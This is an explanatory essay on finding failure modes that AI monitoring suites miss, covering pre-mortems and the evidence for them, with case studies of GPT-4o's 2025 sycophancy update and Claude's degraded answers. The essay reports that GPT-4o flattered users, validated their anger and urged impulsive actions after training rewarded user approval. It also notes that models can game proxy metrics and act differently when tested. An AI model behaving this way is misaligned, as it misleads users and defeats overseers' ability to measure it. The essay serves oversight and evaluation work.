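# Methods for finding failure modes that a planned monitoring suite cannot see

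## What a monitoring suite is and how a failure can escape it

A monitoring suite is the full set of evaluations, user metrics, alarms and human reviews that an AI developer plans to use to learn how its system behaves before and after release. The developer designs most of the suite before release, deciding which tests a new model must pass, which numbers to watch in live use, and how far a number may move before somebody has to look at it. The developer bases these choices on the failure modes it expects, which are specific ways the system can produce an unacceptable outcome, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose or a coding agent deleting a customer's database. The suite may have no measurement that detects a failure mode nobody expected, or only one that detects it by chance.

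AI systems are harder to monitor than ordinary software. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with practitioners in 2025. A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the range of ways people use a real product. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently when they are not.

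### The parts of a suite

In May 2025, days after withdrawing a faulty update to its model GPT-4o, OpenAI listed its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The list is a fair picture of what a large developer does before a launch.

The suite starts with offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks without real users. OpenAI has them for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and it treats the scores as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for how useful the model will be. Offline evaluations are cheap to run and repeatable, and their scores can be compared directly because the old and new versions are given the same questions.

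What a score means for users is less clear. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that a refusal rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common. They propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how often such requests occur in real use

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the developer Anthropic, the refusal rate was 97.8% on self-harm prompts and 95.1% on hateful ones, which look like much the same result. After weighting by how often each kind of request turns up in a large collection of real chats, the figures come to about 1.1 and 6.9 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, a sixfold difference. (The correction assumes that the model treats real requests as it treats test prompts, which is itself open to doubt.)

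Some evaluations can stop a launch and others only inform it. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Its tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress.

In expert testing, people interact with the model directly. OpenAI's staff spend significant time talking to each new version in what they call "vibe checks", relying partly on taste to find problems that the automated tests miss. Red-teaming is a form of expert testing in which testers try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI uses it for frontier models and for products that introduce new risks.

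OpenAI then runs an A/B test on a small number of users, giving some the new version and the rest the old one. The company looks at aggregate figures for thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

After release, monitoring relies on live metrics. Rao and colleagues sort them by what they track: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. An alarm is a threshold on one of these metrics and needs a baseline for comparison, but practitioners at the workshops were not sure they had one. For user feedback, one participant expected that only unhappy people would answer automated surveys, if anyone did.

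The last part is incident reports, which are written accounts of harm or near-harm in use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out the relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 72 covers monitoring of high-risk systems once they are on the market, Article 73 covers reporting of serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 includes a reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Practice is less settled than the law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations differ in how they define, categorise and analyse incidents, and that robust monitoring procedures and reporting templates are lacking. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities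 as work still to do.

Incident reports also over-represent harms that are easy to identify. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who thought incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage, and they cite the worry that a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case.

### Four ways a failure escapes

A blind spot is a failure mode that could occur without any measurement in the suite changing enough to prompt action. Blind spots can arise in four ways, which need different repairs.

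Sometimes a failure escapes because nothing in the suite measures it. For example, a chatbot might start quoting last year's tax allowances when no test in its developer's suite contains a question about tax. Such gaps are to be expected because, as one participant told Rao and colleagues, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Similarly, most of the 210 published safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only risks that researchers had already defined.

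In other cases the developer measures a proxy that does not track the failure. A company might judge its customer-service bot by the share of chats that end without a transfer to a human, and see a record score because the bot has begun telling customers that no human is available. The workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. The law applies with some force to machine learning because training a model on a score rewards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the people who chose the score would have ruled out had they thought of it.

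The same failure can sometimes be classed as either a missing measurement or a bad proxy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of AI agents in production, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy was a bad proxy if the operators used it to judge the agents' general health, but if they used it only to track accuracy, it was correct and what they lacked was a measure of diversity.

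A failure can also escape when a measurement responds to it but averaging, noise or a threshold hides the change. Suppose that users rate 80% of a chatbot's conversations as helpful, and that an update halves this figure to 40% for conversations in Welsh, which make up one in a hundred. The overall rating falls by 0.4 percentage points, to 79.6%. In an A/B test with 10,000 conversations on each side, chance alone routinely produces differences of more than half a point, so the developer could not tell this drop from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, the developer would need roughly 160,000 conversations on each side. However, the original test includes about 100 Welsh conversations on each side, and a fall from 80% to 40% among those is far too large to be chance. The developer could detect the failure by splitting the existing data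 by language, but somebody would have to think of doing so.

Thresholds can also hide slow changes. An alarm that sounds when a rating drops by at least one point from one week to the next will stay silent while the rating falls by 0.3 points a week for half a year.

Finally, people may see the signal and not act on it. For example, a dashboard might show complaints about a medication-reminder app rising week after week, but every team that reads it assumes another team is responsible, and the next release goes out on schedule. Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly. Preventing this kind of escape requires a rule about who must act on which signal; more metrics will not help. This is why OpenAI's distinction between blocking tests and tracking tests matters, since results on a tracking test can get worse without anyone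 having to stop anything.

### Four methods for finding blind spots

Each of the methods examined here gives people a different starting point for the search.

In a pre-mortem, the members of a team assume that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The exercise is quick and needs no model of the system. It can in principle identify any of the four kinds of escape, but the results depend on who takes part.

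Hazard analysis starts from a model of the system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), part of a framework Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, models the system as controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. The analyst asks how each action could be unsafe. The aim is to find hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A system can be in such a state for a long time before any harm occurs. In a model release, the developer is a controller, the launch is an action and the monitoring suite is part of the feedback, so the analysis covers a signal that reaches nobody.

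Metric red-teaming is a search for bad behaviour that a particular metric would score as good, whereas ordinary red-teaming looks for bad behaviour of any sort. It is best suited to the problem of proxies and is of little use where no metric exists.

A coverage audit starts from a list of risks. For each failure mode on the list, the auditor looks for a metric meant to detect it and marks the entry if there is none. The audit will miss any failure mode that isn't on the list.

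### Recall, and why it is hard to measure

The obvious thing to ask of any such method is how much it misses. The measure for this is recall, the share of the failure modes that really exist which the method finds:

recall = real failure modes found ÷ real failure modes that exist

If a system has 40 failure modes and a pre-mortem finds 12 of them, the pre-mortem's recall is 30%. The total is hard to know, because a failure mode that has never occurred, or has occurred unnoticed, leaves no record to count. If a complete list were available, these methods would hardly be needed. There are ways to estimate how many failures remain unseen, but they require further assumptions.

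The numerator of recall is also uncertain. An item on a pre-mortem's list may describe something that could never happen, and even in live use it can take a long time to learn whether an output was wrong. A paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes correct labels for data from live use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable." Recall also depends on how finely the list is divided. If one analyst writes "gives bad medical advice" and another writes thirty entries, one for each type of drug, the same discovery produces two different values for recall.

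Researchers can get around this by choosing a list of failure modes first. Pandey took seven failure modes and found that no standard metric detected more than two of them. The best single metric therefore had a recall of 29% on Pandey's list. Its recall across all the ways those agents can fail is unknown.

A team can also achieve high recall by making a very long list. A list of a thousand conceivable failures will probably include most of the real ones, but it will give engineers almost no help in deciding where to look. Anyone reporting recall should therefore also report the length of the list and the labour needed to check it.

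### What counts as evidence

Because recall is so hard to measure, people who recommend these methods offer other kinds of evidence, some of it much weaker than it sounds. This is partly because the field is young. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The weakest kind of evidence is a count of the ideas a method produced. In a USENIX article, engineers at Google report that STPA turned up hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. This is good evidence that the method is productive and takes a manageable amount of work. It doesn't show how many of the scenarios would ever have happened, or anything about the ones the analysts overlooked.

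Expert ratings of the ideas are a little better, since they weed out the impossible and the trivial. But the raters usually come from the same profession as the people who had the ideas, and they are likely to mark down failures they find far-fetched, which may well include a blind spot.

Retrospective claims are about failures that really happened. The Google engineers make one when they show how an STPA analysis leads to the cause of a 2021 outage. Hindsight weakens these claims, because an analyst who already knows the cause also knows which part of the system to examine closely, and a reader cannot tell how many equally plausible lines of analysis would have found nothing.

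A blind test removes that advantage. The analysts receive a system that has had a real accident or contains a planted failure (a defect put in on purpose), and they do not know what there is to find. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are then both known, at least for the failures in the test. The result still depends on which failures are chosen. A single accident is a sample of one, and planted failures may be easier to imagine than real ones because somebody had to think of them.

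Forecasts checked against later events rank highest, because nobody knew the answer when they were written, including the people who set the test. A forecast must describe the failure specifically enough that it could turn out wrong, since a vague one will eventually match something. Forecasts also take a long time to check, and people often use the good ones to prevent the failures that would have confirmed them. The Google engineers fixed the scenarios they found before any of them caused an outage, so no one will learn how many would have come true.

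## Two failures the metrics did not show: GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's degraded answers in 2025

Judging a method for finding blind spots requires real failures that a monitoring suite missed, documented in enough detail to show how it missed them. Two incidents from 2025 qualify because both developers published what they had measured and what they had missed. In April, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. In August and September, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse. Each company wrote the account of its own failure, and both accounts rely partly on data that outsiders cannot check.

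### How GPT-4o came to flatter

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into a single candidate. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

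The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honesty). The company offered this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. If that assessment is right, testing each change separately could not have exposed the problem, because each had looked beneficial on its own.

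Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If a user wrote that he was about to quit his job in a rage, it might praise the decision instead of asking about his savings.

### The decision to launch

Before release, the candidate faced OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What OpenAI reported for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour |
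| Expert testing | Some testers worried about tone and style; some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations, including answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No result published |
| Red-teaming and tests for severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | No result published; OpenAI reserves these for frontier models and risky new products |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |

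OpenAI had to weigh favourable metrics against the concerns of some testers, who felt uneasy but had no measurements to support them. It chose to launch, and later said it did so because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation). On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable.

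Live monitoring detected in about three days what the checks before launch had missed. By then the update was running in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback. A less conspicuous fault might have lasted much longer.

### A risk OpenAI already knew about

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, which are related problems. But OpenAI had not brought any of this work into its deployment process, which had no evaluation for sycophancy. Anyone comparing the Model Spec with the launch checks could have noticed the gap.

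Some warnings came from outside OpenAI. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in March. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. They were using a version older than the April update, so part of the problem probably predated that update.

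OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gave a harsher account of the launch. According to a summary of the investigation by the technology news site The Decoder, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried a version called "HH" internally, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* gives the same account, in which the team was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

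These versions are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote its account within days, but it had a reason to describe the warnings as vague. The Times published its investigation months later, when people were already calling the fault sycophancy, and its interviewees may have remembered their warnings as more specific than they were. If the testers only sensed that something was off, a method that helped them name the problem might have changed the decision. But if they had already named it, the managers would have learned nothing new from a method for finding failure modes.

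On either version, the failure got through for several reasons. Nothing in the launch suite measured sycophancy. User approval was a poor proxy for benefit to the user, since flattery can raise approval. Thumbs-up ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the A/B test, so behavior that training rewarded was likely to score well in the test too. Finally, people knew that testers were uneasy, but no rule required anyone to act on it.

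Averaging the A/B results may also have hidden part of the problem, but OpenAI published no breakdown of the data, so we can't tell. It said only that the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Splitting the results by subject might have helped, because flattery is likely to do more harm in deeply personal advice than in a request for a recipe. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for such advice more than they had a year earlier.

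A sycophancy evaluation alone might not have stopped the launch, because managers could have used its score only to track progress, as they did with the scores for hallucination and deception.

### What OpenAI promised

Among other changes, OpenAI promised to formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do this even if A/B results looked good and it had only proxy measurements or qualitative judgement to go on. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in the final decision.

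To fill the gap in measurement, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations, A/B tests, and tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. For some releases, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try a model before launch and give feedback directly. It also said it would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

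OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most and is the hardest to check. The company did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before it blocks a launch. Without such a threshold, its managers face much the same choice as they did in April about whether to launch despite testers' objections.

### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality of answer on all of them. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, none involving a new model, that kept it from meeting this aim.

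On August 5 a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share was lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

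The share of people affected was much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of those who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The chance of being affected grows with use. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors clustered because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the original request, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

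Starting on August 25, a configuration error on servers with Google's chips sometimes caused the models to give a high probability to words or characters that rarely belong in the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random from the more likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate procedure to find those candidates, but under certain settings it gave completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024, meant for a related fault, had accidentally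 hidden the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The bug was very hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not publish the share of requests affected by this bug or by the configuration error.

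### Why the evaluations missed the damage

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was measuring roughly the right thing. It normally validates changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also make spot checks, and a change goes first to a small "canary" group. But the evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not spoil the final answer. It also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations.

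Noise in a benchmark score can hide a real decline. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that Claude answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly on the right servers and 75% on the wrong ones. If 16% of the questions go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 0.8 points, to 79.2%. That is less than the score's standard error (the typical size of its chance variation), which is about 1.3 points. At the original rate of 0.8%, the score would fall by only 0.04 points. But if an engineer ran all 1,000 questions once on the wrong servers and once on the right ones, the expected gap would be five points, and a standard statistical test would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting it.

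Where an evaluation runs can therefore matter as much as what it tests. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Users were the first to notice that Claude's answers had degraded. Their complaints in early August looked like normal variation, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic investigated. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and that some suspected the company of throttling its models. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for "detailed community reports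 that helped us identify and isolate these bugs."

The complaints, though, were slow to reveal the problem and hard to interpret. The routing bug ran for 30 days before the first fix. The symptoms differed across platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change, because they had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Privacy rules also restricted their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faulty answers harder to inspect.

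Some observers doubted that better evaluations were the right remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck that there were apparently no unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known right answer. He has a point about the compiler bug, because Claude's ability to recover from mistakes would not affect a test of whether the code ever drops the most likely token. But the test would have had to include the particular settings under which the bug appeared.

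### The problem returns in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The company's checks missed each one in a different way.

Engineers intended one change to clear Claude's old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed unit tests, which is a reason to rely less on Hearn's remedy. It also passed end-to-end tests and several human and automated reviews. Staff who used the product also missed the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

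In another change, the company told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations the team had chosen. During the later investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

Internal tests had shown that the third change, a lower default level of reasoning effort, made responses much faster but slightly less intelligent, so this was not a blind spot. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, and it reversed the change after about a month.

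Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 bugs, but it again credited users with making it possible to find and fix the problems.

### What the two cases require of a method

OpenAI's staff could already name sycophancy as a failure mode, but the company had no measurement for it. A method that listed sycophancy as a risk would have added little unless it also got someone to check whether any launch evaluation covered it and to decide in advance what result would stop the release.

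Anthropic would have passed the first of those checks. In the summer of 2025 it had several metrics related to answer quality, so a reviewer could easily have marked the risk as covered. Exposing the weakness would have required a method for finding how small a decline those metrics could detect, and on which servers. For example, an engineer might ask which metric would move by more than it does in an ordinary week if one request in a hundred got a noticeably worse answer.

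## Pre-mortems: the torpedo experiment and other tests of imagined failure

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but they had no evidence to weigh against the favourable numbers. A pre-mortem is a meeting for people in that position. It takes a few hours at most, less time than any of the other three methods. The psychologist Gary Klein made it popular with a short magazine article in 2007.

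### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a session that starts once the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming tactless. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are recorded. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

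Some organisations have added their own rules. At the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, facilitators forbid talking during the writing, which can last 20 minutes. They may also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, according to EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by contractors of the US Department of Energy. To rank the risks, each participant can put sticky notes on the three that worry them most.

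Advocates give two explanations of why a pre-mortem should work better than asking what might go wrong. One is prospective hindsight, which means explaining an imagined future event as if it had already happened. If the leader declares the failure certain, the team has only the reasons to discuss, whereas a team asked whether a plan might fail can spend the meeting arguing about how likely that is.

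The other explanation is that the exercise makes dissent safe. In an ordinary meeting, a person who points out a flaw looks disloyal, but in a pre-mortem everyone is asked to find flaws. Klein describes a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a fast shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

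McDermott (2023) describes feeling the same reluctance in a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to study the agenda and asked for comments on the plan. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but, like everyone else, said nothing, and this silence was part of the lesson.

If pre-mortems work through prospective hindsight, they should help people think of failures that had not occurred to them. If they work by making dissent safe, they should bring out failures that somebody in the room already suspects. OpenAI's testers mostly needed the second kind of help.

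### What the 30% figure counts

The best-known number about pre-mortems comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, 18 years before Klein's article. According to *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

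Klein's article describes the finding differently, saying that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." The word "correctly" presents a count of ideas as a measure of accuracy. Collins points out the discrepancy, but the stronger reading had already spread. The Savannah River review, which reprints Klein's article as an attachment, tells facilitators that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

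The difference matters for recall. Suppose a team would ordinarily list ten reasons for failure, two of them real, and imagining that failure is certain raises the list to thirteen. If the three additions are as likely to be real as the first ten, the team can expect to find 2.6 real reasons on average instead of 2. If none of the three is real, the team still finds two, and its engineers have three more items to check. The 1989 result is consistent with both cases.

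### The torpedo experiment

Testing whether the additional ideas are right requires a plan whose real problems are known to the judges but not to the participants. *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) used a torpedo project for this. A "black swan" here is a risk that is hard to predict and potentially catastrophic.

In the torpedo experiment, researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. All the teams then received the same plan to modify a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The plan added a proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near the target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

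Observers counted how often team members produced a new risk, built on someone else's idea, offered a different perspective or criticised an idea. The participants rated the collaboration and the technique. A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both. The panel scored the proposed changes in the same way, for creativity and usefulness.

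The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners missed, so the panel could check which teams had named those problems. This is the most valuable part of the design, because it compares the teams' ideas with what happened instead of relying on an expert's opinion of them.

Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes and were better at naming the historical surprises. Gallop's dissertation on the study, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), describes the overall result more modestly, reporting that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

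Collins gives the direction of these results but not their size, so we can't tell from this account how many of the historical surprises a typical pre-mortem team still missed. The sample is also small, because people worked in teams and each team counts as only one independent result. Dividing 101 people into groups of four to six makes between 17 and 25 teams. If there were ten teams for each technique and the panel simply counted the teams that named a surprise, a result of eight against two would be statistically significant by the usual test, but seven against two would not. Significant results from samples this small tend to exaggerate the true difference.

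It is also unclear which part of the pre-mortem helped. Klein's procedure combines imagined failure with silent writing, whereas brainstormers usually talk from the start. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott cite a meta-analysis in which groups brainstorming together produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. If the torpedo teams wrote before they spoke, some of their advantage may have come from writing silently first. A brainstorming group that did the same would have been a fairer comparison.

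Collins does not name the project behind the scenario, but the US Navy's Mark XIV torpedo shows how hard the problems of such an upgrade can be to find and fix. Engineers gave it an exploder that was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate beneath the keel. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy took the torpedo to war in December 1941 without adequate testing. Submarine commanders reported malfunctions, but the responsible bureau did not take their complaints seriously. The torpedo had three faults that masked one another, so the Navy needed 21 months to find and fix them all.

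A pre-mortem collects reasons one at a time, so it is poorly suited to faults that hide each other or do harm only in combination. OpenAI believes its update failed because changes that had each looked beneficial alone did harm together. A participant could write "the changes interact badly", but would need a model of the system to say which ones and how.

### Lower confidence, longer lists and better plans

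Most other experiments have measured something easier to assess than whether the ideas were correct. In a 2010 study by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, which Collins summarises, 178 university students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons.

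Keysor and Veinott's group later compared imagined failure with imagined success and with an unrelated task. They asked 53 students to judge a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password within five days after a possible security breach. Only imagined failure lowered confidence relative to the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the exercise in groups and those who did it alone.

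Lower confidence is useful when a team is too sure of itself, but frightening people about a sound plan would lower their confidence just as easily. After the students in the 2010 study had thought of solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. A launch team could likewise become worried by its list and then reassured by its remedies in an afternoon, before carrying out any of them.

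Longer lists do not reliably change plans either. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people on ten teams through a year-long project. The average team listed 17.8 unique reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams then scaled back their designs.

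Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a similar gap between thought and action. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot (2,345 participants in total), people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and gave reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome not specified as good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Imagined failure reduced confidence, especially compared with imagined success. But it also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. When participants had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction, the groups did not differ in how much they did.

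These were individuals thinking about personal outcomes, and a project team may behave differently. Before a chatbot launch, the same habit would produce explanations such as a journalist publishing an unfair screenshot, a competitor releasing something better, or users ignoring the warnings. All of those could happen, but the developer would not learn from them what its suite fails to measure.

The best evidence that pre-mortems improve plans comes from a test of a short version on a challenge course. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 military cadets at Michigan Technological University who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field problems. Each team used the short pre-mortem on three problems and its usual way of checking plans on the other three. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less likely to fixate on one approach. The course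 took no longer overall. The study measured performance, which is what a team ultimately wants to improve. But the cadets could discover a bad plan within minutes, whereas a blind spot in a monitoring suite may go unnoticed for months.

Veinott is an author of the 2010 study, the password experiments and the game study, so there has been little independent replication.

### Real projects, and the risks they added later

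Reports from working teams are mostly enthusiastic. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used pre-mortems on US defence strategies and plans. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and it always learned something new from the exercise. That standard is easy to meet, since one new idea would be enough.

In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe in more detail what a session produces. Their six-person team was designing a tablet that rural libraries would lend to people with little computer experience, connecting them by video to a human tutor. In about an hour and a half, the team held two pre-mortems and listed 30 failures and 33 solutions. Fifteen of the solutions were new to everyone on the team. Many of the failures were routine, such as a flat battery or a lost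 charger. In another, the device works as designed, but borrowers find it slow or disappointing and give up. Monitoring suites tend to miss this kind of failure, which would not appear in a log of technical errors.

Bettin and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee completeness, and they recommend it for high-hazard systems only as a complement to more deliberate analysis.

The Savannah River review, which has the largest set of numbers, covers 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years. They identified 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 per session and an average of 32. A session took about three hours, including the discussion of remedies.

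EFCOG also tried to estimate how much the sessions missed. After a pre-mortem, projects go through their activities one by one, from design to start-up, and look for additional risks. Of the 425 risks on project risk registers, 313, or 74%, came from the pre-mortems. The other 112 came from the later reviews, and about the same proportion of them were serious.

The firmest conclusion is that the pre-mortems missed at least 112 risks that the sites' own staff considered worth recording. The 313 risks the pre-mortems found are 74% of those found by either exercise, but this is not their recall, because failures that both exercises overlooked are not counted. The later reviewers also started from the pre-mortem's results and looked for additions, so we don't know how many of the 313 they would have found on their own. EFCOG did not compare the registers with what later went wrong on the projects.

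EFCOG suggests two explanations. The later reviewers knew more about the projects, and they had guide lists and a breakdown of the work to prompt them. If the guide lists explain the difference, a team could have used them on the first day.

### GPT-4o's launch as an imagined failure

The standard instruction, that the project has failed spectacularly, would have been a poor one for GPT-4o. It invites people to imagine outages, scandals and jailbreaks, many of which would set off an alarm. To find blind spots, the leader has to rule those out. An adapted prompt might read:

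*It is three months after the launch. The offline evaluations are good, users in the A/B test preferred the new version, thumbs-up ratings are higher than before and no alarm has sounded. The update is harming users. What happened, and why did every number look good?*

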